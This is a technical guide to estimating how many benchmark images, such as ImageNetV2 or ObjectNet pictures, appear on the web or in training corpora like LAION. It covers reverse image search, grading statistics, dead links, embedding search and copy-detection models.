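Each image goes to each engine at least twice, first as the original benchmark file and then as a crop. The crop helps find copies that are themselves cropped or that appear inside a collage or a page screenshot. Every image should be cropped by the same rule, such as taking the largest central square. If a photograph shows a dragonfly, a crop chosen by hand around the insect would probably make Google and Bing return other dragonflies instead of copies of that photograph. For ImageNet-Sketch, a mirrored version is worth adding as a third query.

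ObjectNet's pictures should keep their red border, since a result that shows it must have come from the benchmark.

Submitting 300 images twice to TinEye takes 600 searches, which is two weeks of the free allowance. Google and Bing together need another 1,200 searches by hand. At two minutes each, that is 40 hours of work, so time rather than any fee limits the sample on these engines. The searcher should decide in advance how many results to look through, say the first 50. Otherwise people look longest for the images they expect to find, and the overlap rate depends on how long they looked.

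### What to record

The searcher records every result that might be a copy in a table. For the dragonfly photograph, an entry might give the addresses of the pond-keeping blog's page and the image file, the caption ("red dragonfly on a reed"), the size (640 by 640 pixels) and the alterations (a square crop and heavier compression). It would also give the search engine, the query that produced the result, the date of the search and the country the searcher was in. A saved copy of the results page is useful because the same search may return different results later.

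The caption and size help the searcher judge whether the copy could have passed a filter like LAION's and whether a model could have learned anything useful from it. The searcher needs the page address to look for the copy in a training corpus later.

TinEye can sort its results by "oldest", but the date it shows is the day its crawler first found the picture. TinEye gives the example of a photograph taken on July 21, 2008 that the crawler first found on October 31, 2009, so the photograph may have been online for up to 15 months before it was found. A first-found date before a model's training therefore shows that the copy was already online by then. A copy with a later date may also have been online by then, so the searcher should mark it as undetermined instead of dropping it.

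### Grading the candidates

Two people should separately grade each recorded candidate as an exact duplicate, a near-duplicate or merely a similar image. Shuffling the pairs and hiding which engine produced them helps keep a grader's trust in an engine such as TinEye from influencing the grades. In two similar dragonfly photographs, the same bent reed, drops of water and blurred background shapes are much better signs of a copy than the insect itself, because red dragonflies look much alike. TinEye's comparison view makes these details easy to check by switching back and forth between the query and the match.

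In an example with invented numbers, 80 of the 300 test images have at least one candidate, and the graders judge the closest candidate for each. Both call 12 of them copies (exact or near-duplicates), both call 60 merely similar, and they disagree about 8. They agree on 72 of 80, or 90%, which sounds better than it is, since most candidates are obviously not copies and two careless graders would agree on those too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

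kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one grader called 17 of the 80 candidates copies and the other called 15 copies. If they had assigned these grades at random, both would have said "copy" in 17/80 × 15/80 = 4% of cases and "similar" in 63/80 × 65/80 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

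The overlap rate is 12 in 300, or 4%, if none of the 8 disputed images are counted as overlaps, and 20 in 300, or 6.7%, if all of them are. A third person can grade them to settle the disputes, but the write-up should still give both figures. Barz and Denzler's CIFAR totals rest on one person's grades, so readers can't make this comparison for those totals.

### From hits to an overlap rate

A test image counts as a hit if the graders accept at least one copy of it. The sample's hit rate estimates the rate for the whole benchmark, and its error depends mostly on how many images are searched.

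A benchmark can still contain copies when a search of 300 sampled images finds none. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 1% of its images, or about 100 in a benchmark of 10,000. If a share p of all the images had findable copies, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of images searched gives a quick approximation of this limit.

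With 12 hits, the estimate is 4%. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts the same margin on both sides, works badly for small percentages and can even fall below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a hit rate h in n images, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[h + z²/2n ± z √(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For h = 0.04 and n = 300, this gives an interval of 2.3% to 6.9%, or roughly 230 to 690 images in a benchmark of 10,000. Halving its width requires a sample about four times as large.

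| Images searched | Upper limit with no hits | 95% interval with hits in 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.4% to 4.8% |

A sample of 300 images is large enough to distinguish a benchmark with almost no copies online from one where a tenth of the images have them, but too small to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 5%. Stratifying by class may reduce sampling error a little, which would make these intervals slightly too wide. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for copies that the engines missed or lookalikes that the graders accepted.

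### How many copies the engines missed

Using two engines gives a rough estimate of how many test images have copies that both missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches. Suppose that TinEye found copies of 8 test images and Google found copies of 10, with 6 images on both lists, for a total of 12. Google found 6 of TinEye's 8, or 75%. If Google also found 75% of all the test images in the sample that have copies online, there are about 13 such images (10 / 0.75), and both engines missed about one.

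This estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that Google is no more likely to find a copy that TinEye found than any other copy. But both engines are more likely to have crawled popular pages, so both may miss copies on obscure ones.

Searching for images known to be on the web is a more direct test of the engines. The searcher mixes these images in with the test images and counts how many the engines find. They should be about as obscure as the test images, because famous pictures are easy to find. LAION's published list of image addresses is a good source, since every picture on it came from a web page that a crawler visited. A random sample of the pictures that still download can be used to estimate how often the engines find the kind of picture that ends up in training data. The estimate will be somewhat too high because the surviving pictures are easier to find. Cropping or recompressing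 half of the sample before the search also tests whether the engines find near-duplicates.

Suppose the engines find 40 of 50 such pictures, a detection rate of 80%. The 4% hit rate then suggests a true rate of 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%. With only 50 pictures, the Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 67% to 89%, and that uncertainty alone puts the corrected rate anywhere from 4.5% to 6%. For a search with no hits, the same correction raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.2%.

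### Photographs that should return nothing

Newly taken photographs that nobody has posted can be used to measure how often graders mistake a lookalike for a copy. No copies of these photographs can be on the web, so any match a grader accepts is an error. They should show the same kinds of objects as the test images, since a goldfish on a white background is far more likely to have a convincing lookalike than a cluttered desk. If the benchmark includes landmarks, some of the new photographs should show landmarks from the usual viewpoint. ObjectNet's pictures may not work as a substitute because they have been in circulation since 2019 and copies may be online by now.

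If d is the detection rate and f is the share of new photographs that the graders wrongly accept, then

true rate = (hit rate − f) / (d − f)

With one mistake in 100 new photographs, f is 1% and the true rate comes to (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 3.8%. This is almost the same as the uncorrected 4% because the two corrections nearly cancel.

A small set of new photographs limits f only loosely. Even if the searcher makes no mistakes on 100 of them, the upper limit on f is still 3%, by the same arithmetic as before, and a 3% error rate would explain most of a 4% hit rate. Ruling this out takes about as many new photographs as test images, which would nearly double the manual searching. A searcher who can't do that much should at least report f with its upper limit.

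### Pages that host the benchmark

Many hits will be on pages that exist because of the benchmark, such as dataset viewers, code repositories and papers that print example images. It is better to count these hits separately than to discard them, because a crawler can collect these pages like any others. For example, ImageNetV2 came out in 2019, so pages hosting it could have entered a corpus collected for a model released in 2021. A dataset viewer may also show the class name next to the image, which gives a model a more useful caption than most websites would.

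A match on an ImageNetV2 picture's original Flickr page shows that the picture is still public, but not that anyone else copied it. Reporting matches on source pages, benchmark pages and all other pages separately lets readers choose the match rate that answers their question.

### Results that change

TinEye adds to its index continually, so the same query can return more copies next month. If a study is spread over two weeks to stay within TinEye's free allowance, the last images are searched against a slightly larger index than the first. Shuffling the images and controls together prevents this from favouring any class. Results can also depend on location, since Google's "About this image" is available only in some regions, and Microsoft notes that the features of Bing's Visual Search vary with the device, market and browser version. Repeating 30 of the searches at the end, ideally from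 another country as well, shows how much the results have changed.

A search with no results is weak evidence that an image is not on the web. TinEye cautions that the image may still be on social media or on pages it has not indexed.

### Private test images

Some benchmark makers keep their test images off the web to prevent overlap, and a reverse image search can undo that because it sends each image to the company running the search engine. TinEye promises on one help page never to add searched images to its index and to keep them only briefly to show the results, but in its search guide it promises not to save them at all. These promises don't cover searches through Google, Microsoft or Yandex.

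Uploading an image file is better than submitting its web address, because the second method requires the image to be on a public page, where any crawler can collect it. For private images, it is safer to build a reverse image search over one's own collection. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, describes tools for doing this. They can't search the whole web, but they can compare private images with any pictures the searcher has already downloaded.

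### The Google Images probe of ImageNetV2

The best-known use of public reverse image search in the debate about CLIP is much less systematic than this. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP models with ImageNet-trained ones on 7 test sets of unaltered pictures, 3 of artificially altered pictures and 11 kinds of deliberate attack. CLIP showed higher effective robustness on the unaltered pictures but did worse on most of the rest. On Stylized ImageNet, for example, CLIP's ResNet-50 got 12.7% right, while the ImageNet-trained version got 20.2%. They suspected that CLIP did well on the unaltered pictures because its training data contained some of them.

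Since they could not search that data in full, they used Google Images as a stand-in. They submitted pictures from ImageNetV2 and report that Google found "very similar (or even the same) images", with some examples in an appendix. They do not say how many pictures they submitted, how they chose them or how many had a copy, and they describe no controls. This was a side check, and they also re-scored CLIP on test sets after removing suspected overlap.

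The examples of the same picture show that some ImageNetV2 images were on the public web when the researchers searched. This is not surprising, since all ImageNetV2 images came from Flickr and the matches may include the original pages. The "very similar" pictures are weaker evidence that the test images were online, because Google returns similar pictures for almost any photograph of a common object, and would probably have done so even for one taken on the day of the search.

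The examples also don't support an overlap rate, because the rate depends on how many pictures the researchers tried. If they found copies of 5 out of 10, it could be very high, but if they found 5 out of 500, it would be about 1%. Google Images is also a poor stand-in for CLIP's training data because its index is far larger than CLIP's 400 million pictures, so it will contain copies of many images that CLIP wasn't trained on.

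ImageNetV2 was also an odd choice of benchmark, because CLIP's results there needed the least explanation. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 52.6% on it, ten points below the ImageNet-trained version. But it beat that version on ImageNet-R (60.5% against 35.1%) and ImageNet-Sketch (35.5% against 22.2%). The case for CLIP's robustness depends much more on these renditions and sketches, and Wang and colleagues report no Google searches for either.

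## From a copy on the web to a copy in the training data

If a reverse image search finds the dragonfly photograph on a pond-keeping blog, then a copy is online today. Whether a model trained on that copy depends on several other conditions, and the results page has no information about most of them.

### From the blog to the model

For a corpus like LAION's, the copy must have been online before the crawl, and the crawler must have read the blog's page. Common Crawl doesn't visit every page, and a recent monthly snapshot has around 3 billion pages, according to *LAION-5B*. The image and its alt-text must then have passed the filters. LAION started from about 50 billion images and removed around 90% of them by testing how well each image matched its alt-text.

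The picture must also have been at its address when someone tried to download it. Crawling and downloading are separate jobs, as Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains. The crawler stores the page's HTML, which contains only a link to the picture, and another program downloads the picture later. A team that trains on LAION's published list has to download the pictures again, so the link must still work then.

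Finally, the team must have trained the model on the picture. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues cut LAION-400M to 199 million images before training by removing duplicates and very similar pictures. Pruning like this usually leaves one picture from each group of similar ones, but that picture may be a lookalike rather than the copy.

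As an example with invented numbers, suppose the blog's copy had an 80% chance of being online in time. If it was, the crawler had a 30% chance of reading the page. The pair then had a 50% chance of passing the filters, well above LAION's average because the caption describes the picture accurately. The link had a 90% chance of working at download, and the team had a 95% chance of using the picture. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions held, so they multiply:

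0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.10

Four of the five figures are at least 50%, yet the chance that the model trained on this copy is 10%. If a search finds one such copy for each of 12 test images in a sample of 300, the expected number of these 12 copies in the corpus is about 1. The hit rate is then 4%, but the expected overlap rate is 0.4%.

### Several copies, and late ones

If ten websites have a copy and each copy has a 10% chance of reaching the model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.10)^10, or 65%. Duplicate images are common in these datasets. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B, about one in eight images. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found some images at more than one URL in the English part of LAION-5B, and a check for repeated URLs can't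 catch these duplicates.

The 65% is too high because it was calculated as if each copy's chance of reaching the training data were independent of the others'. Suppose the doubt about the date concerns the photograph itself, so that there is an 80% chance that all ten copies were online in time and a 20% chance that none were. If they were online in time, each copy has a 12.8% chance of reaching the training data. The chance that at least one does is then 0.80 × [1 − (1 − 0.128)^10], or 60%, and it can't exceed 80% however many copies there are.

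If a copy was uploaded after the dataset's last crawl, the first figure is zero, and so is the product. LAION-5B draws on Common Crawl data up to September 2022, according to LAION (2024), so a copy that the blog first posted at a new address in 2023 can't be in it. This rules out only the blog's copy, because the same photograph may have been on Flickr since 2013.

### Trained on, but not found

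The opposite error is to find nothing and conclude that the model never saw the picture. The page that held it may have disappeared since it was crawled. For *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, researchers tried in August 2026 to download pages recorded in earlier crawls. They recovered 75% of the HTML pages from June 2025 but only 19% of those from February 2013. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a much smaller loss, from Pew Research, which found that about 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later. The two figures cover different kinds of site, and the *RefinedGAW* researchers obeyed sites' crawling restrictions, so some of the pages they missed may still exist. Even a 38% loss is a serious problem for checking ImageNetV2, whose photographs date from 2012 to 2014.

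Other copies sit on pages that no search engine ever indexed, although Common Crawl may have.

The effect on an empty result is easy to calculate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of a benchmark's images are in the corpus. A search finds a copy of 40% of these and of 3% of the other images. For an image with no hit, the chance that it is in the corpus is

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.97) = 3.2%

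The empty search has lowered the chance only from 5% to 3.2%. A hit would have raised it to 41%.

### Dating a copy

A copy was online by TinEye's first-found date at the latest, and an archive can often show that it was there earlier. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated captures of web pages, and a capture from 2016 that shows the dragonfly photograph proves the blog had posted it by then. The picture itself has to appear in the capture, because an archive may have saved a page's text without its images. If a capture from 2020 lacks the picture and one from 2022 has it, the blog posted it between those dates. The date printed on a blog post is weaker evidence, since a blogger can add a picture to an old post.

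A missing Wayback Machine capture proves little. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues looked up 1,000 dead image links from CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs that the DataComp project released in 2023. The Wayback Machine had records for only 21.3% of the links.

Common Crawl publishes an index for each snapshot, so the searcher can look up whether and when it crawled the blog's page. The snapshot's metadata also shows the picture's tag and caption at the time of the crawl. A site that blocks the crawler now may have allowed it then. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may read on a site, but Hong and colleagues point out that many sites began restricting AI crawlers only in 2023. CommonPool's snapshots are older, running from 2014 to 2022.

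### Looking up the address

If the corpus has a published list of links, the quickest check is to search it for the copy's address. This has to be the address of the image file, because LAION-5B has no column for the page where the link appeared, as Spawning notes. A website may serve one picture at several addresses, for instance in different sizes, so the file name and caption are worth searching for too.

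In the invented example, each discovery replaces one or more of the uncertain figures with certainty:

| Evidence | Chance that the model trained on the blog's copy |
|---|---|
| Search hit only | 10% |
| Archive capture from before the crawl | 13% |
| Common Crawl record of the page with the picture's tag | 43% |
| Image address in the link list | 86% |

The last row is enough without the two above it, because a pair on the list must already have been crawled and have passed the filters. Archives and crawl records are more useful when there is no list to consult.

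An address can also mislead, because the picture there can change. Spawning gives the example of a link that first led to a picture of a cactus and later to one of a platypus. To detect such changes, LAION computed an MD5 hash of every image in LAION-5B in early 2023. An MD5 hash is a short code computed from the exact contents of a file, and unlike a perceptual hash, it changes completely if a single byte does. If the file at an address still has the recorded hash, it is the file that was there in early 2023. If the hash differs, the picture may have been replaced, or the website may have recompressed it.

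Hashes also allow a search without downloading images. LAION used 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations to find illegal images in its list without opening a link. A searcher with access to the recorded hashes could compare them with the hashes of a benchmark's files. This would find only byte-for-byte copies, so the result would be a minimum for the overlap rate.

### What happened to LAION's lists

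From 2021, anyone could search LAION-400M by image or text on a public website that Schuhmann and colleagues had set up. LAION later offered the same kind of search for LAION-5B. LAION's *CLIP-Retrieval Update* (2023) announced a new search index that users could also download and run themselves.

On December 19, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. It then compared its list of links with hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. On August 30, 2024, it released the result as Re-LAION-5B in two versions, "research" and "research-safe". Both also leave out some image-text pairs that LAION's filters flagged as unsafe, and "research-safe" leaves out most sexual content.

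LAION reports that Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion pairs, about 5% fewer than LAION-5B. Re-LAION-5B adds nothing new, so any address in it was also in LAION-5B, but an address missing from it may still have been in the original.

Both versions are on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. Users must log in, state their affiliation and accept conditions. LAION's research-safe list of English pairs takes up 467 GB without any images. LAION offers a revised LAION-400M list under similar conditions. Hugging Face has disabled at least one third party's copy of the original, and its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to the new version.

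The public search tools are less available than the lists. Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that LAION's search website was no longer accessible, though its code could still be run locally. Have I Been Trained, Spawning's site for searching the dataset, was under maintenance according to *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in a third-party catalogue. Anyone planning a check in 2026 will therefore probably need to download a list and search it on their own machine.

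### Dead links

Two teams that download images from the same list of links at different times get different datasets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues obtained 377 million images from LAION-400M because some links were missing or broken, while OpenCLIP, the open replication of CLIP, had been trained on 400 million. Some of the 23 million missing images may be copies of test images, and a count of overlap in the smaller download would not include them.

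The losses grow with time. CommonPool's makers had downloaded every image before they listed it in 2023. When Hong and colleagues tried a random 12.8 million of the links in April 2025, 21.4% failed. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports a similar loss, with 98.3 million of 128 million sampled images still accessible. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76.1% of the 372 million DataComp links tried by April 2026 were downloaded.

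A failed download does not always mean the picture is gone. In 6.5% of cases the server refused access, slightly more often than it reported that the file no longer existed. A person with a browser might still see some of the refused pictures, and a search engine might still find them.

Minimum-size rules can remove more pictures than dead links do. Oh and colleagues discarded images whose shorter side was under 256 pixels, and only 39.6% of the links they tried produced a usable image. The same rule would remove about half of LAION-400M, judging by the image sizes Schuhmann and colleagues published. Two models described as "trained on LAION" may therefore have been trained on quite different pictures, so the searcher should look for each team's download date and size rule.

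If 3% of test images have a match in a download that recovered 76% of the links, and each had only one copy in the full dataset, the original overlap rate was about 0.03 / 0.76 = 3.9%. This assumes that dead links were as likely as working ones to lead to a copy. LAION's original embeddings avoid the problem of dead links, because LAION computed them from the pictures it had when building the dataset.

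### When the maker hasn't released the data

No list of the original CLIP's training images is available, but Radford and colleagues disclosed that one source was a filtered part of YFCC100M, a public collection of about 99 million Flickr images. *LAION-5B* notes that the filtering left 15 million images. ImageNet's validation images and ImageNetV2 also came from Flickr, so a searcher who knows a test photograph's Flickr page can look it up in YFCC100M. A photograph found there had roughly a 15% chance of being in the filtered part. Its title and description help refine this estimate, because Radford and colleagues kept photographs with titles or descriptions in ordinary English. The photograph may also have entered CLIP's training data from another source.

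Overlap can be much higher when a benchmark and the training data share a source. When Radford and colleagues checked CLIP's training data for test images, they found the highest overlap rate, 21.5%, for Country211, a benchmark they had built from YFCC100M.

The date a copy was first posted can also rule it out. Ramos and colleagues list ObjectNet, which came out in 2019, among the benchmarks created after the cut-off for CLIP's training data. A copy first posted in 2020 or later therefore can't have been in that data, even though OpenAI didn't release CLIP until 2021. For other models, when the maker gives no cut-off, the release date is a safe substitute, but it rules out fewer copies.

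### Inferring from the model's behaviour

A membership inference test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether it was trained on a particular picture. With CLIP, the tester could compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the dragonfly photograph and the blog's caption. Training CLIP on an image and its caption raises their similarity, so an unusually high value would suggest that CLIP was trained on this pair.

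However, a model can give a clear photograph and an accurate caption a high similarity score even if it was not trained on them. The tester therefore needs a comparison group of pairs that were certainly not in the training data but are otherwise alike. Photographs taken after the training cut-off were not in the data, but they may not be alike in other ways, because newer cameras and different captions could affect the similarity. The test would then detect a picture's age instead of whether the model was trained on it. Training a second model without the suspected pair, as Wang and colleagues did to measure memorisation, avoids this problem but requires the rest of the training data.

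Even a fairly accurate test gives many false alarms when overlap is rare. Suppose a model trained on 3% of a benchmark's images, and the test flags half of these and 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 images, it correctly flags 150 and wrongly flags 485, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged images are in the training data. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% raises that share to 61%. An accuracy figure for such a test is therefore not much use without the false-alarm rate.

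Measuring these error rates requires pictures known to be in or out of the training data, and a list of links doesn't fully establish that. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) describes tests on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B. About 10% of the links were dead, and the researchers could not guarantee that every picture they counted as training data had been used. If a tenth of those pictures had not been, a perfect test would appear to miss 10% of the training pictures. The actual error is probably smaller, because the researchers could only test pictures whose links still worked, and a link that was dead during training is unlikely to have started working again.

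Output from image generators is sometimes stronger evidence. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, given captions from their training data, produced images almost identical to the originals. A near-exact reproduction of a distinctive photograph is hard to explain unless the model trained on a copy. Failure to reproduce a photograph is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on it. The method doesn't work on CLIP, because CLIP doesn't generate images.

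### What model makers report

Some developers have searched their own training data for test images. Ramos and colleagues summarise three such checks. Researchers who trained a model on Instagram pictures found overlap of less than 1% with four common validation sets, including ImageNet's. OpenAI found overlap of up to 21.5% for CLIP, and the OpenCLIP team found 1% to 5% between LAION-400M and its benchmarks. These figures can't be used to rank the corpora, because each team used a different detection method and different benchmarks. The DataComp team went further and removed images that matched its evaluation sets before releasing CommonPool, but this protects only the benchmarks it checked against.

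Ramos and colleagues want independent checks as well, partly because people later use models for tasks that the makers never tested. Outsiders can run such checks only if they know which corpus a model was trained on. In its 2024 announcement, LAION named Gemini, Claude, Llama and Gemma among the models whose makers did not disclose their training data or how they had assembled it. LAION promotes open datasets, so it has an interest in contrasting them with undisclosed ones.

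Some newer releases do list their sources. Oh and colleagues identify the nine public collections behind their 2026 release of about 490 million captions, including DataComp and three LAION subsets. Hugging Face also links datasets to models. Its page for the English Re-LAION list shows 33 models trained or fine-tuned on it, including the vision networks InternViT-6B and EVA-CLIP-8B. These links help identify which corpus to search, but they don't provide an overlap rate and can point to the wrong version. The entry for EVA-CLIP-8B was last updated in February 2024, six months before Re-LAION came out, so that model must have trained on the original list.

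## Searching the training data itself

When a training corpus is open, a searcher can run a reverse image search on the training images instead of the public web. A match shows that the corpus contained a copy, which a hit on TinEye or Google can't show. But the searcher has to build the search engine first, and the measured overlap rate depends heavily on the criteria for counting two images as the same.

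### Building the search

A private reverse image search has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every picture in the corpus.
2. Store the embeddings in a nearest-neighbour index, which lets a program quickly find the embeddings closest to a given one.
3. Compute an embedding for each test image in exactly the same way, and look up its nearest neighbours in the index.
4. Keep the pairs whose cosine similarity is above a match threshold.
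5. Look at the remaining pairs and discard those that aren't copies.

For LAION-400M, the first step is already done because LAION published the embeddings. These include embeddings of images whose links have since died, although nobody can view those images in step 5. CommonPool's metadata also includes embeddings from two CLIP models, according to *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the dataset.

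Most indexes save time by sorting the embeddings into groups and searching only the groups nearest to the query, so they can miss the true nearest neighbour if it is in another group. When Ramos and colleagues put all 407 million LAION embeddings into one index, it retrieved poorly. They split the collection into parts of a million images and built a separate index for each, so every query searched some of every part.

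A one-off check may not need an index. Comparing ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with all 407 million embeddings takes about 20 trillion comparisons. Each embedding has 512 numbers, so that is about 20 quadrillion multiplications and additions, which a graphics processor doing 100 trillion operations per second would finish in about four minutes. Reading the roughly 400 gigabytes of embeddings from disk would take longer. Exhaustive search is slower than an index for a single query, but it can't miss a nearest neighbour.

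The requirement in step 3 to work "in exactly the same way" is easy to get wrong. Ramos and colleagues found that LAION's published embeddings did not fully match the ones OpenAI's CLIP software produces, and they had to resize their test images as LAION's search software does. Such a mismatch can lower the similarity scores of true copies and make the overlap look smaller than it is.

A simple test exposes such faults. Before using its search, DataComp ran ImageNet's training images through the whole pipeline and confirmed that it flagged 100% of them as duplicates. A searcher can do the same with a few hundred images from the corpus, each of which should come back as its own nearest neighbour.

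### A perceptual hash on a small example

The oldest kind of detector uses a perceptual hash instead of an embedding. One example is the 64-bit code described earlier for fingerprint searches. A 9-bit version is small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a program shrinks the dragonfly photograph to 3 rows of 4 grey squares, with brightness from 0 for black to 255 for white. For each pair of neighbours in a row, it writes 1 if the left square is lighter than the right and 0 if it isn't. If the first row is 200, 180, 184, 150, the program writes 101, because 200 is higher than 180, 180 is lower than 184, and 184 is higher than 150.

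| Version | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Code | Bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 184, 150 | 120, 60, 130, 110 | 90, 100, 70, 40 | 101 101 011 | |
| Brightened and recompressed | 221, 203, 202, 171 | 139, 82, 149, 131 | 111, 119, 92, 61 | 111 101 011 | 1 |
| Left quarter cropped off | 180, 183, 173, 150 | 60, 107, 123, 110 | 100, 80, 60, 40 | 011 001 111 | 4 |
| Mirrored | 150, 184, 180, 200 | 110, 130, 60, 120 | 40, 70, 100, 90 | 010 010 001 | 7 |

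Brightening raises all the squares together, so most comparisons come out the same. Only one bit changes, where two squares were almost equally bright. The crop changes 4 of the 9 bits, and an unrelated picture would differ in 4.5 on average, so the searcher can't use this hash to tell the two apart. The mirrored copy matches even less well, but the searcher can fix that by also hashing a mirrored version of each test image. Crops have no such simple fix because they can start and end anywhere.

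Allowing more bits to differ would catch more copies but also produce many more accidental matches. Searching 407 million pictures for 50,000 test images means comparing 20 trillion pairs. If the 64-bit codes were random, a limit of 4 differing bits would produce about one accidental match, and a limit of 8 would produce about 5,700. Real pictures would produce more accidental matches than random codes.

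Hashes are still useful for a quick first count because they are small and fast to compare. Ramos and colleagues note that the OpenCLIP team used pHash, a perceptual hash, to get its overlap figures of 1% to 5% for LAION-400M. Such figures probably miss many cropped copies.

### What went wrong with CLIP's own embedding

Embeddings from a large network handle crops better, and a trained CLIP model already provides them. OpenAI's researchers first checked for overlap by searching for test images in CLIP's embedding space, but they gave this up because it flagged distinct images as duplicates and missed some real duplicates.

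CLIP gave almost perfect similarity scores to pictures that weren't copies, such as photographs of different soccer balls or of different flowers of the same species. CLIP's training moves each picture's embedding towards its caption's embedding, so two photographs that people would caption "a soccer ball on grass" end up with nearly the same embedding.

It also missed some copies. Programs use different rules for merging pixels when they shrink a picture, and on fine textures such as fur or stripes, two rules can leave visibly different patterns. The researchers repeatedly found surprisingly low similarity between two versions of the same picture resized by different rules. A web copy has nearly always been resized by someone else's program, so this fault affects the very pictures an overlap check is meant to find.

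They trained a ResNet-50 as a replacement, using about 30 million pictures from CLIP's training data. A program randomly cropped and zoomed, stretched, shrank and enlarged, slightly rotated, compressed and shifted the colours of each picture, using a randomly chosen resizing method. The network learned to give a picture and its altered version similar embeddings while keeping them away from all the other pictures in the batch. For example, a picture of a soccer ball had to be close to its own crop and far from pictures of other soccer balls. The loss was the one used for CLIP, with altered pictures in place of captions.

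By the end of training, the network picked the right picture nearly 100% of the time. That test was much easier than searching the full corpus, because each batch had only 1,712 pictures. If one picture in a million looked more like the query than the query's true copy did, the network would fail about 0.2% of such tests, but in a corpus of 400 million, about 400 pictures would rank above the copy.

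The researchers therefore set a separate threshold for each benchmark by looking at the nearest neighbours by eye, rather than relying on the training score. They chose thresholds that kept nearly all the matches genuine while missing as few copies as possible. With these thresholds, they found no overlap for 9 of 35 benchmarks, and a median overlap of 2.2% across all 35. One of the nine was ObjectNet, where any match would have been an error because the benchmark is newer than CLIP's training data.

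Some false matches remained. Many of the matches in CIFAR-100 were wrong because its pictures are so small that different birds or planes against the sky can look the same. In Kinetics-700, a benchmark of video clips, many matches were black frames between scenes, which are identical but show nothing of the clip's content. The researchers also conceded that they could not measure how many copies they had missed among 400 million pictures.

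### Copy-detection models

OpenAI's replacement was an early copy-detection model, and better ones are now free to download. A widely used example is SSCD, which Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, developed at Meta for finding reposted images. Its training penalty has two parts. The first resembles OpenAI's. For a picture i and its altered copy j, it is

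−log [ exp(s(i,j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i,k)/τ) ]

where s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch, including j, and τ is a constant (0.05 here) that makes small differences in similarity count for more. The penalty is low when the copy is much closer to the picture than anything else in the batch.

The second part depends only on the nearest picture that isn't a copy. It is −log of the distance to that picture, multiplied by a weight of 30. Moving two lookalikes from 0.1 apart to 0.2 reduces it by as much as moving them from 0.5 to 1.0, so the push is strongest when two different pictures, such as two photographs of red dragonflies, are very close together.

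When Pizzi and colleagues raised the weight of this second part in a preliminary experiment, the network got better at finding copies but worse at classifying ImageNet images. Copy detection requires keeping different pictures of dragonflies apart, even though grouping them together helps classification. OpenAI's trouble with soccer balls was therefore not specific to CLIP, and a network that is better at recognising objects isn't necessarily better at recognising copies.

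The test of SSCD used a million reference pictures and 50,000 queries, 10,000 of which were altered copies of a reference picture. Suspected matches for all the queries are ranked in a single list, and the score is high if the true copies come first. A detector can therefore score well only if one threshold works for every query, as an overlap count requires. SimCLR, a network trained in a similar way but for general use, scored 13.1 out of 100, and the best SSCD model of the same size scored 61.5. In a step-by-step comparison, adding the second part of the penalty raised the score from 33.0 to 50.4, more than any other single change.

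A further correction raised the figure from 61.5 to 72.5. Some pictures resemble many others, so a high similarity is weaker evidence that they have been copied. The correction starts with a query's similarity to a candidate and subtracts the query's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a background collection that contains no copies. In an invented example, a product photograph on plain white has a similarity of 0.70 to a candidate and an average of 0.55 to its background neighbours, while a cluttered street scene has 0.60 and 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.15 and 0.40, so the street scene is the more convincing match despite its lower raw similarity.

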